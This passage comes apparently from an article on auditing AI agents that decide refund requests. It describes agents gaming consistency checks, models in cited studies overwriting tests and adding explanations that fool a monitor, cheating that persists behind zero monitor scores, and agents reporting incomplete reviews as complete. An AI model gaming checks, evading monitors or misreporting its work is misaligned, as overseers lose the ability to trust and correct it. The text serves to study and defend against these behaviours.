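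Requiring both checks to agree raises the share of blanket rules missed from 10% to 19%. Flagging a run when either check fires would miss only 1%, but about 65% of the flagged runs would not involve a blanket rule. The survey study *More than just noise* likewise tried a broader definition of carelessness, to see whether relying on one instructed question had missed careless respondents. Flagging on either check is reasonable for deciding which runs to investigate, but an accusation should require both checks to agree.

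### What happens when agents train against the checks

These error rates can change once a company rewards an agent for passing the checks. If training penalizes A for making the same decision every time, A could learn to refuse 15% of requests at random, which would give it exactly the right spread. It would still refuse only about one of the eight bad planted requests, and only 74.5% of its decisions would stay the same in a repeat run.

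If training then rewarded consistency, A could refuse every order whose number ended in 00 through 14. It would then make the same decision each time it saw the same order, and it would also pass a shuffle. But it would still fail the planted cases, and changing a return date would never change its decision.

Models have made comparable adjustments in reward hacking experiments. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. The model lost reward whenever a monitor, an automatic check for cheating, flagged its answer. Most runs still ended in cheating. When the monitor was an LLM judge, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the judge slightly more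 likely to miss the cheating.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing some at random. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit. A refund check that always misses faulty kettles is therefore more dangerous in training than one that misses the same number of requests at random.

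Runs with the same reassuring score can also behave very differently. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, penalized a model for settling on its final answer early in its reasoning, which was a sign of cheating in their programming task. The median score ended at zero in all six runs with this penalty, but the share of cheating answers ranged from 9% to 94%. In some runs, the model learned to write generic planning before giving the same kind of cheating answer. Tests not used in the training reward revealed the difference.

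A check can still work after a model has been trained against it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating responses after their scores had been used as part of the reward. But when training adjusted the model directly to lower a monitor's score, none of the four monitors tested flagged anything in the same set. None of these results comes from an agent deciding a batch of cases, so they don't show how quickly one would learn to disguise a blanket rule.

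A company training a refund agent should therefore keep some checks out of training. Planted and edited cases are the best ones to hold back, because they test the decisions themselves. Fresh cases also matter for the retailer, even if it never trains a model. If it keeps rewriting its prompt until the agent passes the same 16 planted cases, those cases are no longer a fair test.

### After a positive finding

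The retailer should void every decision that an agent made without assessing the request, including the correct ones. For D, that means all of the last 140 decisions, even though 119 of those customers deserved their refunds. The first 60 can stand if D handled the planted cases among them correctly. For A and B, the retailer has to redo the whole folder.

Software should submit the voided requests one at a time. Telling the agent to divide up the work is less reliable. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to subagents (copies of a model that each do part of a job), the agents covered more files, but they still reported 50.3% of the incomplete reviews as complete. Separate calls needn't cost much more than a batch, because many services can store and reuse the shared instructions. Xie and Alanwar recommend this arrangement for ambiguous items.

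Smaller groups are a compromise with some support. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to select papers for a literature review. The model found 66.8% of the eligible papers when it received all 1,131 records at once and 82.6% when it received them in files of about 100, though the study wasn't designed to show that file size caused the difference. Repeating the smaller-file procedure changed 94 decisions, 29 of them on eligible papers that only one run had kept. For refunds, the retailer could run each voided request twice and send disagreements to a person.

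Reading every document can even be cheaper than filtering by rules. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna read every document for $29 and found 80.8% of the right ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, which relied on filtering rules, cost $36 and found 62.8%. Luna also selected more wrong documents than Sol, so its selections would need checking.

An agent can still apply a blanket rule when it combines the results. In the contradiction task, Claude Opus 5.5 had subagents read all 290,956 documents, and they marked 5,161 as uncertain. It inspected 30 of these and included all 5,161 in its answer. The retailer should therefore send uncertain refunds to a person instead of letting the agent decide them as a group. On a task about medical errors, Opus 5.5 told its subagents to expect errors in about half of the notes, when only 3.8% had one. Even after two rounds of review, about half of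 the notes they flagged had no error. For this reason, the retailer also shouldn't tell the new agent that the last one approved too much.

Each new decision should cite details from its request, such as the return date and receipt number, so that a program can check them against the file. Asking agents to report findings as they go may also encourage them to read each file. When Shin's agents had to report on each file before opening the next, the share that followed the procedure rose from zero to between 50% and 100% for five of six older models. That doesn't show that their decisions improved, so the new batch needs its own planted cases.

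Finally, the retailer should switch to scoring the work by balanced accuracy, which gives good and bad requests equal weight, so that blanket approval scores no better than a coin toss. The same measure helps when choosing a replacement. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, defining the best as the one that most reliably ranked other models by how often they misbehaved. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.
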